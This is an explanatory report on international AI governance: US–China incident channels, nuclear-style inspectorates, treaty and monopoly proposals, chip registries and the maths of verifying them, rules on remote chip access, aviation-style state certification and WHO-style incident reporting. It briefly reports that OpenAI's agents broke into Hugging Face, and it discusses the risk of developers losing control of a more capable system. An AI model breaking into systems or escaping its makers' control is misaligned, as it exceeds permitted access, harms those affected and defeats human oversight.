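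Researchers have suggested making the promises more exact. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes two papers from a dialogue that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants to explicitly ban AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems by itself, and to protect energy, finance and healthcare.

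Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise the two governments could use the same phrase for different degrees of automation. The Shenzhen understanding has this problem. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

Jiang's final proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate within minutes. Officials from the first country could use the hotline to explain that the response was an accident, or that they were still investigating.

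A hotline helps only if someone answers it. Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023 after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, explains that Chinese officers won't talk to their American counterparts until the leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. A hotline can't prevent a crisis that moves faster than that. Agreeing in advance on what software must never do by itself might help more, because it wouldn't depend on anyone answering a call. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

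### Why neither side has gone further

After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because China wanted to stop American progress. He also opposed sharing, arguing that the leader in a race doesn't open up to its rivals. He estimated the American lead at a year or more, and said some people put it at two. Epoch AI's measurements suggest an average of seven months, so he may think the United States has more to protect than it does. In Shenzhen he said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, but added that someone had to watch it carefully.

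Bessent sees no contradiction between competing with China on AI and negotiating with it. He told CNBC that American laboratories must stay ahead because they are the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that keeping humans in military decisions had nothing to do with competition. Keeping the two separate makes small agreements easier to reach, because neither side has to give up any competitive advantage to sign one, but it also means the agreements can't slow the AI race.

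China has been more willing than the United States to discuss AI in arms control terms. Its foreign ministry assigns AI to the same department as nuclear weapons and missiles, while in Washington several agencies share responsibility for it. In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that military AI could lead to miscalculation and that humans should keep control of weapons. But the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and Liao says the Chinese armed forces want it to make decisions faster than their opponents. Beijing is unlikely to give up that advantage for a general principle.

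China also insists that AI safety must not become an excuse for technological barriers. This means treating AI more like nuclear energy than nuclear weapons, as something every country may develop so long as it avoids certain military uses. Non-nuclear states obtained a similar promise of access to civilian technology in the NPT talks. If Beijing took this view, it would probably ask for more American chips in return for accepting limits. But Washington is restricting access further. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

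The two governments want different things from a larger bargain. The United States wants to keep its lead, and China wants access to the equipment that would help it catch up. The draft treaty would require both to give up the race, which neither has offered to do.

### Risks the channel can't reach

The incident channel works best for an accident that one government notices and wants to explain. Many AI dangers don't meet those conditions. A company may be slow to find out what its own AI agents have done, and a government that attacked on purpose would have no reason to tell the truth.

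Criminals take no part in the dialogue between Washington and Beijing. Bessent blames Chinese open-weight models for AI-based cyberattacks, but a warning to Beijing would not retrieve the copies that criminals already have. The two governments could discuss which models developers should publish next, but nothing they have announced commits them to do so.

The channel also doesn't include the other nuclear powers. In 2022 Britain and France joined the United States in promising to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Russia and North Korea have been less reassuring. Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system for launching a nuclear strike if an attack cuts off the leadership. According to the Modern War Institute, Russia is the only state to have said it is willing to deploy a fully autonomous nuclear-armed weapon, an underwater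 drone called Poseidon. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

The channel also does nothing about what worries Hendrycks and Scher most, that a developer could lose control of a system more capable than its makers. Both governments allow their companies to keep training stronger models, so an American or Chinese company could build such a system without breaking any understanding between Trump and Xi. The first notice on the incident channel might come too late to stop it.

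## Which international institutions have been proposed instead?

Researchers, politicians and company heads have proposed an international AI inspectorate, a treaty modelled on the NPT, a single developer for the whole world and a shared research laboratory. By December 2026 governments had created none of these on a worldwide scale. The European Union could enforce rules on models in its own market, but no global body could inspect a developer or stop a training run.

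Most of these proposals still depend on the United States and China, because if either refused to join, the institution would leave out several of the leading developers. A wider institution could add neutral inspectors and give other countries a reason to cooperate.

### An inspectorate like the IAEA

Altman and Guterres both suggested in 2023 that AI might need a counterpart to the IAEA. In a May statement, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues said such an agency should cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits and restrict how developers released the most powerful ones.

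The IAEA has about 180 member states, and its inspections, called safeguards, work much like a financial audit. A country without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material. Each plant measures what comes in and what goes out, and takes stock at regular intervals. Inspectors then check the figures with a simple sum:

missing material = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

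Between inspections, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved nuclear material. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb. If the plutonium is in a form a state could use quickly, inspectors aim to detect the loss of that amount within a month. When they find a serious problem, they report it to a board of 35 governments, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The IAEA itself cannot punish anyone.

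Measurements are never exact, so a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1 per cent could lose track of 80 kg, enough for ten weapons. The accounts also leave out secret sites. Iraq ran a hidden programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting the facilities it had declared. Most countries have since accepted a stricter agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and take swabs for traces of uranium or plutonium.

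Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that such methods would fail with AI. A bomb needs special materials that leave measurable traces, whereas AI is mostly software with many uses, and open-source release makes it even harder to contain. They also wrote, in June 2023, that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although the break-in was far from a catastrophe.

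The objection is strong for model weights because the inspectors' sum can't detect copying. A plant has less plutonium after a theft, but a developer whose weights are copied still has the originals, so nothing is missing. The objection is weaker for training, which Afina and Lewis acknowledge can take supercomputers. An agency could count the chips and account for their time, though small errors would matter here too, since one per cent of a year's work by 100,000 H100 chips would be enough to train DeepSeek-R1 about three times.

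Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments had to negotiate the line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology, and that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were arguments about where that line was. In the 2015 agreement with Iran, for example, diplomats let the country enrich uranium to 3.67 per cent, a limit they chose for that deal. This history answers critics, who often say that AI lacks the clear line nuclear technology has. AI negotiators could settle on a compute threshold in the same way, but they would have to revise it far more often.

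Her history gives less reason to expect that governments would do this quickly or well. They took more than a decade after the Second World War to set up the IAEA, and they adopted the methods they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones. With a similar delay after Altman's suggestion, an AI agency would be set up in about 2035.

Such an agency would have little difficulty with the number of AI developers or their private ownership. The IAEA already inspects more than a thousand sites, including reactors that belong to private companies. Deciding which countries to inspect would be harder. Under the NPT, the five nuclear-weapon states open only the civilian sites they choose to offer. If the leading AI powers got the same privilege, inspectors would spend most of their time outside the two countries with nearly all the leading developers. The agency also couldn't recall model weights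 once they were published, so its best chance of controlling them would be to inspect models before release.

Afina and Lewis prefer drug regulation as a model. They suggest that AI products could go through a staged release with audits and risk assessments, similar to how the US Food and Drug Administration reviews a drug before a company may sell it. This fits private ownership well, since drug companies are private too. But a national regulator controls only its own market, and the developer would already have trained the model by the time the regulator refused approval.

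### A small club that shares the benefits

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares three arrangements that states could set up to govern AI with military uses. It also discusses a fourth possibility, in which one country gets so far ahead that it can set the rules alone.

The least demanding arrangement is called NPT+. A few major powers would keep the most advanced AI to themselves, agree on how they may use it and stop it from spreading. Other countries would get its economic benefits, perhaps by sending requests to models that stay on those powers' servers. Belfield's proposed NPT for chips is similar.

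Members would mostly track goods that cross borders, which is less intrusive than inspecting what happens inside a country. A small membership would also make it easier to identify who was responsible if something went wrong. Powerful states tend to accept such arrangements because the arrangements protect their position. The United States has unilaterally imposed part of one by restricting exports of advanced chips.

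Emery-Xu and colleagues expect much of the trouble to come from inside the club. Members' companies want to sell the technology to countries outside it, and members' governments overlook violations by their friends. During the Cold War, Western countries kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc through a strict export-control committee, CoCom, but a looser arrangement replaced CoCom when the threat faded. Private ownership would make this pressure worse for AI, because the club would need the cooperation of the same companies that were losing sales.

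A small club also helps less if its members keep taking serious risks. The superpowers eventually had little use for more warheads, but nobody knows whether AI developers will reach a similar point. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe if each developer starts with a 1 per cent chance per year of causing one, independently of the others.

| Each developer's yearly risk | 2 developers, 20 years | 2 developers, 50 years | 14 developers, 20 years | 14 developers, 50 years |
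|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 per cent | 33% | 63% | 94% | Over 99% |
| Halves every year | 4% | 4% | 24% | 24% |

The starting figure is only an assumption, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. Cutting the number of developers from fourteen to two permanently prevents most of the danger if the risk falls quickly, but only delays the catastrophe if the risk never falls.

Published weights are a serious problem for NPT+, since a country that can download a strong model doesn't need the club's permission to use it. Members would have to stop their own companies from publishing weights. They would probably also need to let another body decide when they could withdraw access, to make restricted access an attractive substitute.

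### Verified limits for the leaders too

Emery-Xu and colleagues' second arrangement would limit AI development itself, including by the leading powers. In one version, each government enforces a cap on its own developers, and an outside body may check compliance. In a stronger version, an international body has some direct control, such as the power to refuse permission for a large training run. The draft treaty to stop before superintelligence is a detailed example, though it puts two governments in charge.

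This approach deals best with the problem of published weights, at least for future models, because a model that nobody has trained can't leak. It is also the arrangement that private ownership might help. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that states are notorious for breaking treaties, while companies are subject to the law. Even countries well behind in AI can fine Google billions of dollars. A government might also welcome outside inspectors at its companies, because the inspectors' reports would reassure other governments more than the government's own reports would. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that the advantage of private ownership will last, since they expect governments to become more directly involved in developing AI.

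Inspectors would have to detect a violation early enough for other states to stop it before it changed the balance of power. If a secret project needed twelve months to succeed and inspectors took nine to find it, other states would have three months to stop it. Simple rules shorten the time to detection, so a limit on the size of training runs is better than a rule about their purpose. The planners of 1946 likewise thought simple rules for uranium were better than rules about its purpose.

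Missing the deadline could be disastrous. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that one successful violation might make the violator too strong for anyone to punish, so the threat of retaliation would no longer keep the parties in compliance. Patience and good faith between the two powers would not solve this problem.

They also find no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The great powers could give up biological weapons in 1972 because they had nuclear ones, and they did so without inspections. The missile defence treaty signed that year restricted systems that didn't work well, and the United States left it when the technology looked more promising. Later treaties did include inspections, but the countries that gave up chemical weapons could rely on other arms, and the INF Treaty let both sides keep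 missiles launched from ships and aircraft.

This record is a reason for doubt, but it covers very few relevant cases, because hardly any technology apart from nuclear weapons has been both so powerful and so hard to replace.

A cap might also create new dangers. If the leaders had to wait at a fixed limit, others could catch up, and more and more countries would be able to reach a breakthrough by violating the cap. Without a cap, the leader might get so far ahead that its rivals stopped trying. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this a real drawback of limits, although this holds only if a leader without rivals would behave well.

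### A single developer for the world

The third arrangement is an international monopoly, which would revive the Atomic Development Authority of the 1946 plans. One international body would control something that every advanced AI project needs, probably the supply of the best chips. Its member states would share the benefits, and much of the programming and data analysis could still take place outside it.

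Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than a cap. Under a cap, companies and governments keep their large computing clusters, so inspectors have to find out what each cluster is being used for. Under a monopoly, nobody else may own such a cluster, so inspectors only have to find out whether any others exist. If bigger projects also kept getting better results, the monopoly might stay so far ahead that few would try to compete.

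In return, governments would give up control over a technology their security might depend on. A state or group of states that captured the international body could dominate everyone else. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest two protections. Training might require digital keys from several powers, so that no run could start without their consent. Alternatively, the body could put its data centres where any major power could destroy them if it had to.

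The argument about monitoring is less convincing for AI than it was for uranium. In 1946 uranium had few other uses, so an authority could own all of it without running other industries. AI companies use the same chips to train models and to serve customers. If the monopoly owned every large cluster, it would run a large part of the world's commercial computing. If it left some clusters with companies, inspectors would have to check that nobody was using them for training, and the monopoly would lose much of its advantage in monitoring.

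A monopoly would reduce the number of frontier developers to one, but governments would first have to close or buy out the companies' frontier work. That would be extremely expensive, as would a single state nationalising its own developers. Models already published would remain in circulation, and better training methods would let outsiders do more with fewer chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that if even modest AI could help someone make a biological weapon, controlling the frontier would not be enough.

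They conclude that it is too soon to say which of the three arrangements is most feasible. The 1946 precedent doesn't settle the question, because the authority failed before it could be tested.

### A laboratory like CERN, or a genome project

CERN is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European states founded it in 1954, and about two dozen now fund it. The psychologist Gary Marcus called for an AI equivalent in 2017. In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen used CERN as a comparison for a set of large AI computing centres that Europe planned to build with private partners.

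People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for two different kinds of institution. Emery-Xu and colleagues list it as a proposal for an international monopoly that would replace private developers at the frontier. The European centres also described this way would give researchers and companies more computing power and leave every existing developer in business. A joint laboratory with no power over other developers would increase the number of developers.

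CERN's history offers little guidance on how to replace private developers, because no company was trying to sell the results of particle collisions. CERN's annual budget is also less than $2 billion, an amount Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in less than three weeks in the third quarter of 2026. To lead in AI, an international laboratory would need many times CERN's budget, and its member governments would have to keep paying as costs rose.

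Coral, in *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence*, considers the nuclear analogy counterproductive and prefers the Human Genome Project as a precedent. That project ran from 1990 to 2003, mostly with American public money, and involved laboratories in six countries. In 1996 the laboratories agreed to release new stretches of DNA sequence within about a day. A private company, Celera, started a rival project in 1998 and planned to charge for access to its data. The public project sped up in response and kept its data free.

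A public project can prevent one company from controlling a scientific resource, but in this case it didn't prevent a race, and the competition sped up the work. An AI project on the same principle would presumably publish its models' weights. This would help countries that can't afford to train their own, but it would also defeat any attempt to keep a dangerous ability from spreading. A joint laboratory that worked only on safety research could publish much more freely. It would also be easier to start, because governments could fund it without restricting anyone.

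### What the existing bodies can do

Most of the international bodies that deal with AI can advise governments but have no authority over developers.

| Body | Who takes part | What it can do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 independent experts | Publish assessments | Preliminary report in July 2026; full report due in 2027 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, with companies and other groups | Hold talks and look for common ground | Next meeting on 3–4 May 2027 in New York |
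| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them with a veto | Make decisions that bind every UN member | Has held meetings on AI since 2023 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states | Promote cooperation | States signed the founding agreement in July 2026 |
| AI summits | Governments and companies | Issue voluntary declarations and promises | Britain, South Korea, France and India have hosted them |
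| Network of national AI institutes | Ten founding members, including the EU | Develop and compare tests of AI models | Began work in November 2024, without China |

Only the Security Council could impose rules on a country that didn't want them, and it is unlikely to do so because the United States could veto them even if the other fourteen members agreed. At the council's meeting on 23 September 2026, the United States opposed a global regulatory body, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Britain and France wanted more than voluntary action by companies, and China called for stronger regulatory frameworks. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

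Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*. He also asked for common tests and ways to verify each country's commitments. Governments could agree to such a ban by treaty without creating a new regulator, which might make it easier for Washington to accept. But compliance would be hard to check, as with any ban on particular uses of AI.

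Afina and Lewis also proposed an AI body inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the UN scientific panel is close to that proposal. The panel's role is scientific rather than regulatory (Engadget, *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*). Its preliminary report warned that by the time the evidence is conclusive, it may be too late to act (panel press release, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The panel also found more than 40 sets of AI rules and ethical guidelines around the world, but hardly any tests of whether they work (WAM, *AI moving faster than governments can keep up*, 2026).

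Advice from expert panels can lead to rules. The climate panel began work in 1988, and its first report helped governments to negotiate a climate treaty in 1992. Governments did not agree on binding cuts in emissions until 1997, and those covered only some countries. AI experts may also find it harder to earn governments' trust. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that they have closer ties to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists who worked on government programmes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) warns that expert panels lose authority when they fail to balance scientific independence with usefulness to governments.

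The Global Dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, reported afterwards that governments still disagreed about the scope, priorities and "institutional forms" of AI governance. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have the harder task of finding common understandings on the main priorities before the UN reviews its wider agreement on digital technology in September 2027. Even if the co-chairs succeed, governments would not be obliged to solve the problems they agree on.

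China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the agreement sets out broad aims, such as keeping AI beneficial, safe and fair, but mentions no power to inspect developers or set binding rules.

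WAICO could still matter for open-weight models, because most of the leading ones come from China. If Beijing decided to restrict their publication, WAICO would be an obvious place for it to offer members something in return. The organisation could not arrange a similar exchange for closed American models without the United States.

The summits have mainly produced promises. In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing safety frameworks. In Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. The national institutes have more technical expertise. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI can measure a model's capabilities, which any inspectorate would need to know. But AISI depends on developers for access to unreleased models and can't block a release.

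### Countries left outside

Guterres objected in Shanghai in July 2026 to a handful of countries or companies controlling AI, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table," as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). According to the UN panel, many developing countries already depend on AI that they can't build, inspect or adapt. A club of leading AI countries would ask them to follow rules written by the governments whose companies sell them that AI.

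The objection is that countries outside the club would have no say over risks that could harm them and might not get a fair share of the benefits. NPT+ tries to address the sharing of benefits but can do little to give these countries a say, and Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that it would probably divide the world into haves and have-nots. India refused to join the NPT because it considered such a division unjust, and later built nuclear weapons.

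Sharing the benefits is also difficult. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN's plans to spread AI rely on private investment and could therefore leave poorer countries more dependent on the firms that already dominate. China's offer is modest so far. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars. If the places were shared equally among the 134 developing countries that negotiate as a bloc at the UN, each would get fewer than 40.

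Fairness also has practical value. The leading powers have good reason to include the few other countries that have large data centres or a strong developer. Countries without either have less bargaining power, but they could still host a developer that wanted to escape the rules. The more an agreement restricts work in member countries, the more a developer might pay to operate elsewhere.

Giving every government a say can prevent any decision. The UN's Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, produced major treaties every few years during the Cold War but has produced none for more than 25 years. A body that needed agreement from 193 governments would probably move too slowly to govern AI, where the leading company can change within weeks.

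The IAEA's board is a compromise between the two. Some of its 35 seats go to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the rest, taking region into account. No country has a veto. An AI agency could choose its board the same way, which would address part of Guterres's objection without requiring every government to agree. The United States and China would almost certainly get seats, but they would have to accept that other countries could outvote them.

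## Can rules be attached to chips, companies and incidents rather than to a treaty between powers?

Governments can regulate AI without a treaty between the United States and China. Every developer needs chips, investors and a country to work in, and many will eventually have an accident to report, so a government can attach rules to any of these. By December 2026 the United States was deciding who could rent advanced chips abroad, California required developers to report serious incidents, and OpenAI had agreed to admit outside evaluators. Nobody had set up a system to certify the countries that host developers, though aviation has had such a system for decades.

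A single government or company can start most of these schemes, so they are quicker to set up than a world agency. But a government acting alone can bind only those it has some leverage over, and the power to stop a large AI project still lies mainly with the country that hosts its data centre.

### Counting chips

Only a few companies can make the chips that frontier developers use. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC dominates both the making of advanced processors and the packaging that joins them to memory, and only three firms make the memory.

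Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that chips are the best input to control because a government can count them and keep people from using them, whereas data, training methods and finished models are easy to copy. They describe an international registry to which chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an advanced chip. Each chip would need an identifier that is hard to forge, and engineers have not settled on a cheap way to add one. Even so, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a chip registry as feasible in less than a year.

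Someone would then have to check the registry against the real chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adapts nuclear inspection methods for this. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random, ask data centres to produce those chips and examine them for tampering. They would also count the chips in server rooms, look for hidden rooms and leave cameras behind. Instruments on the machines at chip factories would count the chips produced.

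Random checks work well against large diversions. If M of N registered chips are missing, each check has a probability of M/N of selecting a missing one. The number of checks, n, needed for a 90 per cent chance of detecting at least one missing chip solves (1 − M/N)ⁿ = 0.1. The table applies this formula to the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide.

| Chips missing from their registered sites | Random checks needed |
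|---|---|
| 100,000 | 460 |
| 10,000 | 4,650 |
| 1,000 | 46,500 |
| 16 | 2.9 million |

Baker reports that IAEA inspectors verified 25,000 seals in 2019 and 2020, so an agency of similar size could handle the first two rows of the table. It could not use this method to police the 16-chip limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

Confirming a chip's location doesn't show what it is computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest six ways to find out. Three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between them, and sensors that measure, for example, power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and spying. They think each of the six could eventually verify compliance on its own. Much of the equipment hasn't been built or tested, and for now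 a determined state could probably get around it. Whistleblower programmes could start sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

### Chips that nobody registered

The weakest step is finding chips that people bought before the registry began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could watch registered chips and track new ones even if a violation required only a small number of chips. As the number required fell, finding hidden chips would become impossible much sooner than those other tasks, because a small data centre looks like any other building.

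Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, leaving 4.5 million untraced. It has matched only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings, but it looked only for large sites. Governments with customs and sales records could do better. Satellites reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough to power 10,000 H100 chips. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden site of that size could match the training run behind DeepSeek-R1 in twelve days and reach 10²⁶ operations in under ten months.

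Hidden chips fall behind newer ones, so this problem would shrink if tracking new chips worked. But as the compute needed for a given task falls, old chips become good enough for more tasks.

Nuclear inspectors have a better record at declared sites than at finding secret ones. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures, but that an earlier IAEA system repeatedly missed undeclared plants. In three of the four countries where the IAEA investigated such plants, it did so mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies. AI inspectors would probably need the same help, which would give countries with good spies the most influence over who gets investigated.

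### Are chips like uranium?

Chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment in one respect. Sastry and colleagues note that each sensitive item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chipmaking have only one. But chips emit no radiation, so detectors at a port can't find them, and an inspector can't swab a wall to learn whether a room once held them.

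A chip is more like a centrifuge, which enriches uranium, than like the uranium itself. Training doesn't use up a chip, and its owner can switch it from a permitted job to a forbidden one within minutes. Counting chips also does little to control who runs a model once its weights are public.

The supply of chips may also widen, as the supply of uranium did when the Soviet Union turned to poorer ore. ASML's lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, are much harder to replace than ore because they took decades and billions of dollars to develop. But Sastry and colleagues warn that American export controls give other countries a reason to build a supply chain without American parts, and China's Huawei already designs AI chips that Chinese factories produce. A rival willing to accept worse chips at a higher cost could eventually escape the registry, so chip controls are better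 at delaying rivals than at keeping a technology scarce permanently.

### Chips for Peace and Pax Silica

In 2024 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, one of Sastry's co-authors, proposed a bargain based on control of the supply chain, called "Chips for Peace" after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. The United States and its allies would promise to regulate their own frontier developers for safety, to share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and to keep chips from anyone who would undercut the first two promises. A country that wanted the chips would have a reason to accept the safety rules. The proposal depends most on the first promise, because countries that don't regulate their own companies have little standing to demand that others do.

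Washington has since built a coalition that has some of the right members but a different purpose. Pax Silica, launched in December 2025, is meant to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. It has 24 signatories, and Philstar's *Pax Silica* (2026) reports that Taiwan takes part without having signed. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, says "there's no ceiling to technology", and *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) reports that the administration regards AI as a source of growth rather than something to constrain. Pax Silica therefore resembles O'Keefe's third promise without the first.

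On 15 November 2026, ten participants signed a declaration in San Francisco that they would protect sensitive technologies together. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists five proposed working groups, including one on supply chains and one on security. Taiwan, home of TSMC, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, were not among the ten. The day after Singapore signed, the US government named it as one of five countries with a higher than normal risk of passing chips on to unauthorised buyers.

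### Licensing rented chips

That list was part of a new American rule on renting computing power. Export controls already stopped companies from shipping the most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries' data centres. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

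Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at roughly 750 H100 chips, which could match DeepSeek-R1's training run in about five months. Data centres must find out who owns their customers. Owners of chips already in place also need permission to start renting them to a restricted company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

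Exporters will have to keep records of who uses their chips, which is a first step towards a registry. Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

Enforcement is likely to be slow. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that American agencies were still investigating in November 2026. The limit applies to one data centre or a linked group, so a company could apparently still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected ones. The rule may also be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department used to advise that export controls didn't cover renting out computing power,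 and had backed a bill to extend its authority.

The rule has a more basic limitation as a model for AI safety: it governs who may use the chips, not what they may build, so it places no new duties on an American company with a million of them. China also has no reason to join a registry run by a coalition that is trying to keep it behind. Baker observes that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. A registry built for export control might develop the same way, but only if the United States let others inspect its chips too.

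### Certifying countries, as aviation does

An airline can fly abroad because other countries trust the regulator in its home country. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well each state enforces them, but it can't ground an aeroplane. Governments put pressure on each other by restricting access to their own airports. If the United States finds that a country's regulator falls short, that country's airlines can't add American routes. India lost its top US rating in January 2014 and regained it in April 2015, after hiring more safety inspectors.

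In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and eleven colleagues propose the same arrangement for AI. A new international organisation would set minimum standards and certify states, and each state would license and inspect its own developers. Certified states would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states chips. The organisation might make both restrictions a condition of keeping a certificate.

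Having foreign inspectors examine national regulators would suit an industry of private companies, as it suits airlines. The inspectors would rarely need access to a company's model weights. They would need to do few audits, since only about six states have much authority over the fourteen developers in the October ranking.

The hardest step would be refusing a certificate to the United States or China. A country that banned every product made with American AI would hurt itself badly, and a customs officer can't tell which model helped design a product. Customs controls would barely affect open-weight models, because people download them.

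Aviation also shows the risk of relying on a powerful state's regulator. American officials let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and most other countries accepted the result. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. After the second, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did.

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) identifies two common failures of certification: certificate holders don't really follow the rules, or they follow them but the rules don't achieve their aim. The second is a serious risk for AI. Aviation rules draw on a century of crashes, while *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that nobody has a reliable way to detect harmful outcomes from an AI system before they happen. A state could therefore earn its certificate honestly and still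 host a dangerous model.

Such rules would probably not cover military AI. The aviation treaty covers only civil aircraft, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that civilian AI laws often exempt defence and national security, with the EU AI Act as the clearest case.

### Reporting incidents, as health authorities do

The International Health Regulations, in force since 2007, require 196 countries to warn the World Health Organization (WHO) about dangerous outbreaks. A state has 48 hours to assess an urgent event by asking four questions:

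- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification.

Governments could adapt this test for AI with few changes. The July break-in at Hugging Face was both serious and unusual, so it would have met the test. Because the duty to report falls on states, each government would also need a law like California's that requires companies to report incidents to it first.

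The regulations worked only partly in 2020. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China noticed a statement about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority. The WHO asked Beijing for details the next day and got them on 3 January, although the rules call for a first reply within 24 hours. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then or soon afterwards, but the sequence became public only on 11 January, when a Shanghai team released it before the government did. Officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The WHO's emergency committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, and the director-general declared an international emergency on 30 January. Many governments then did little for another month.

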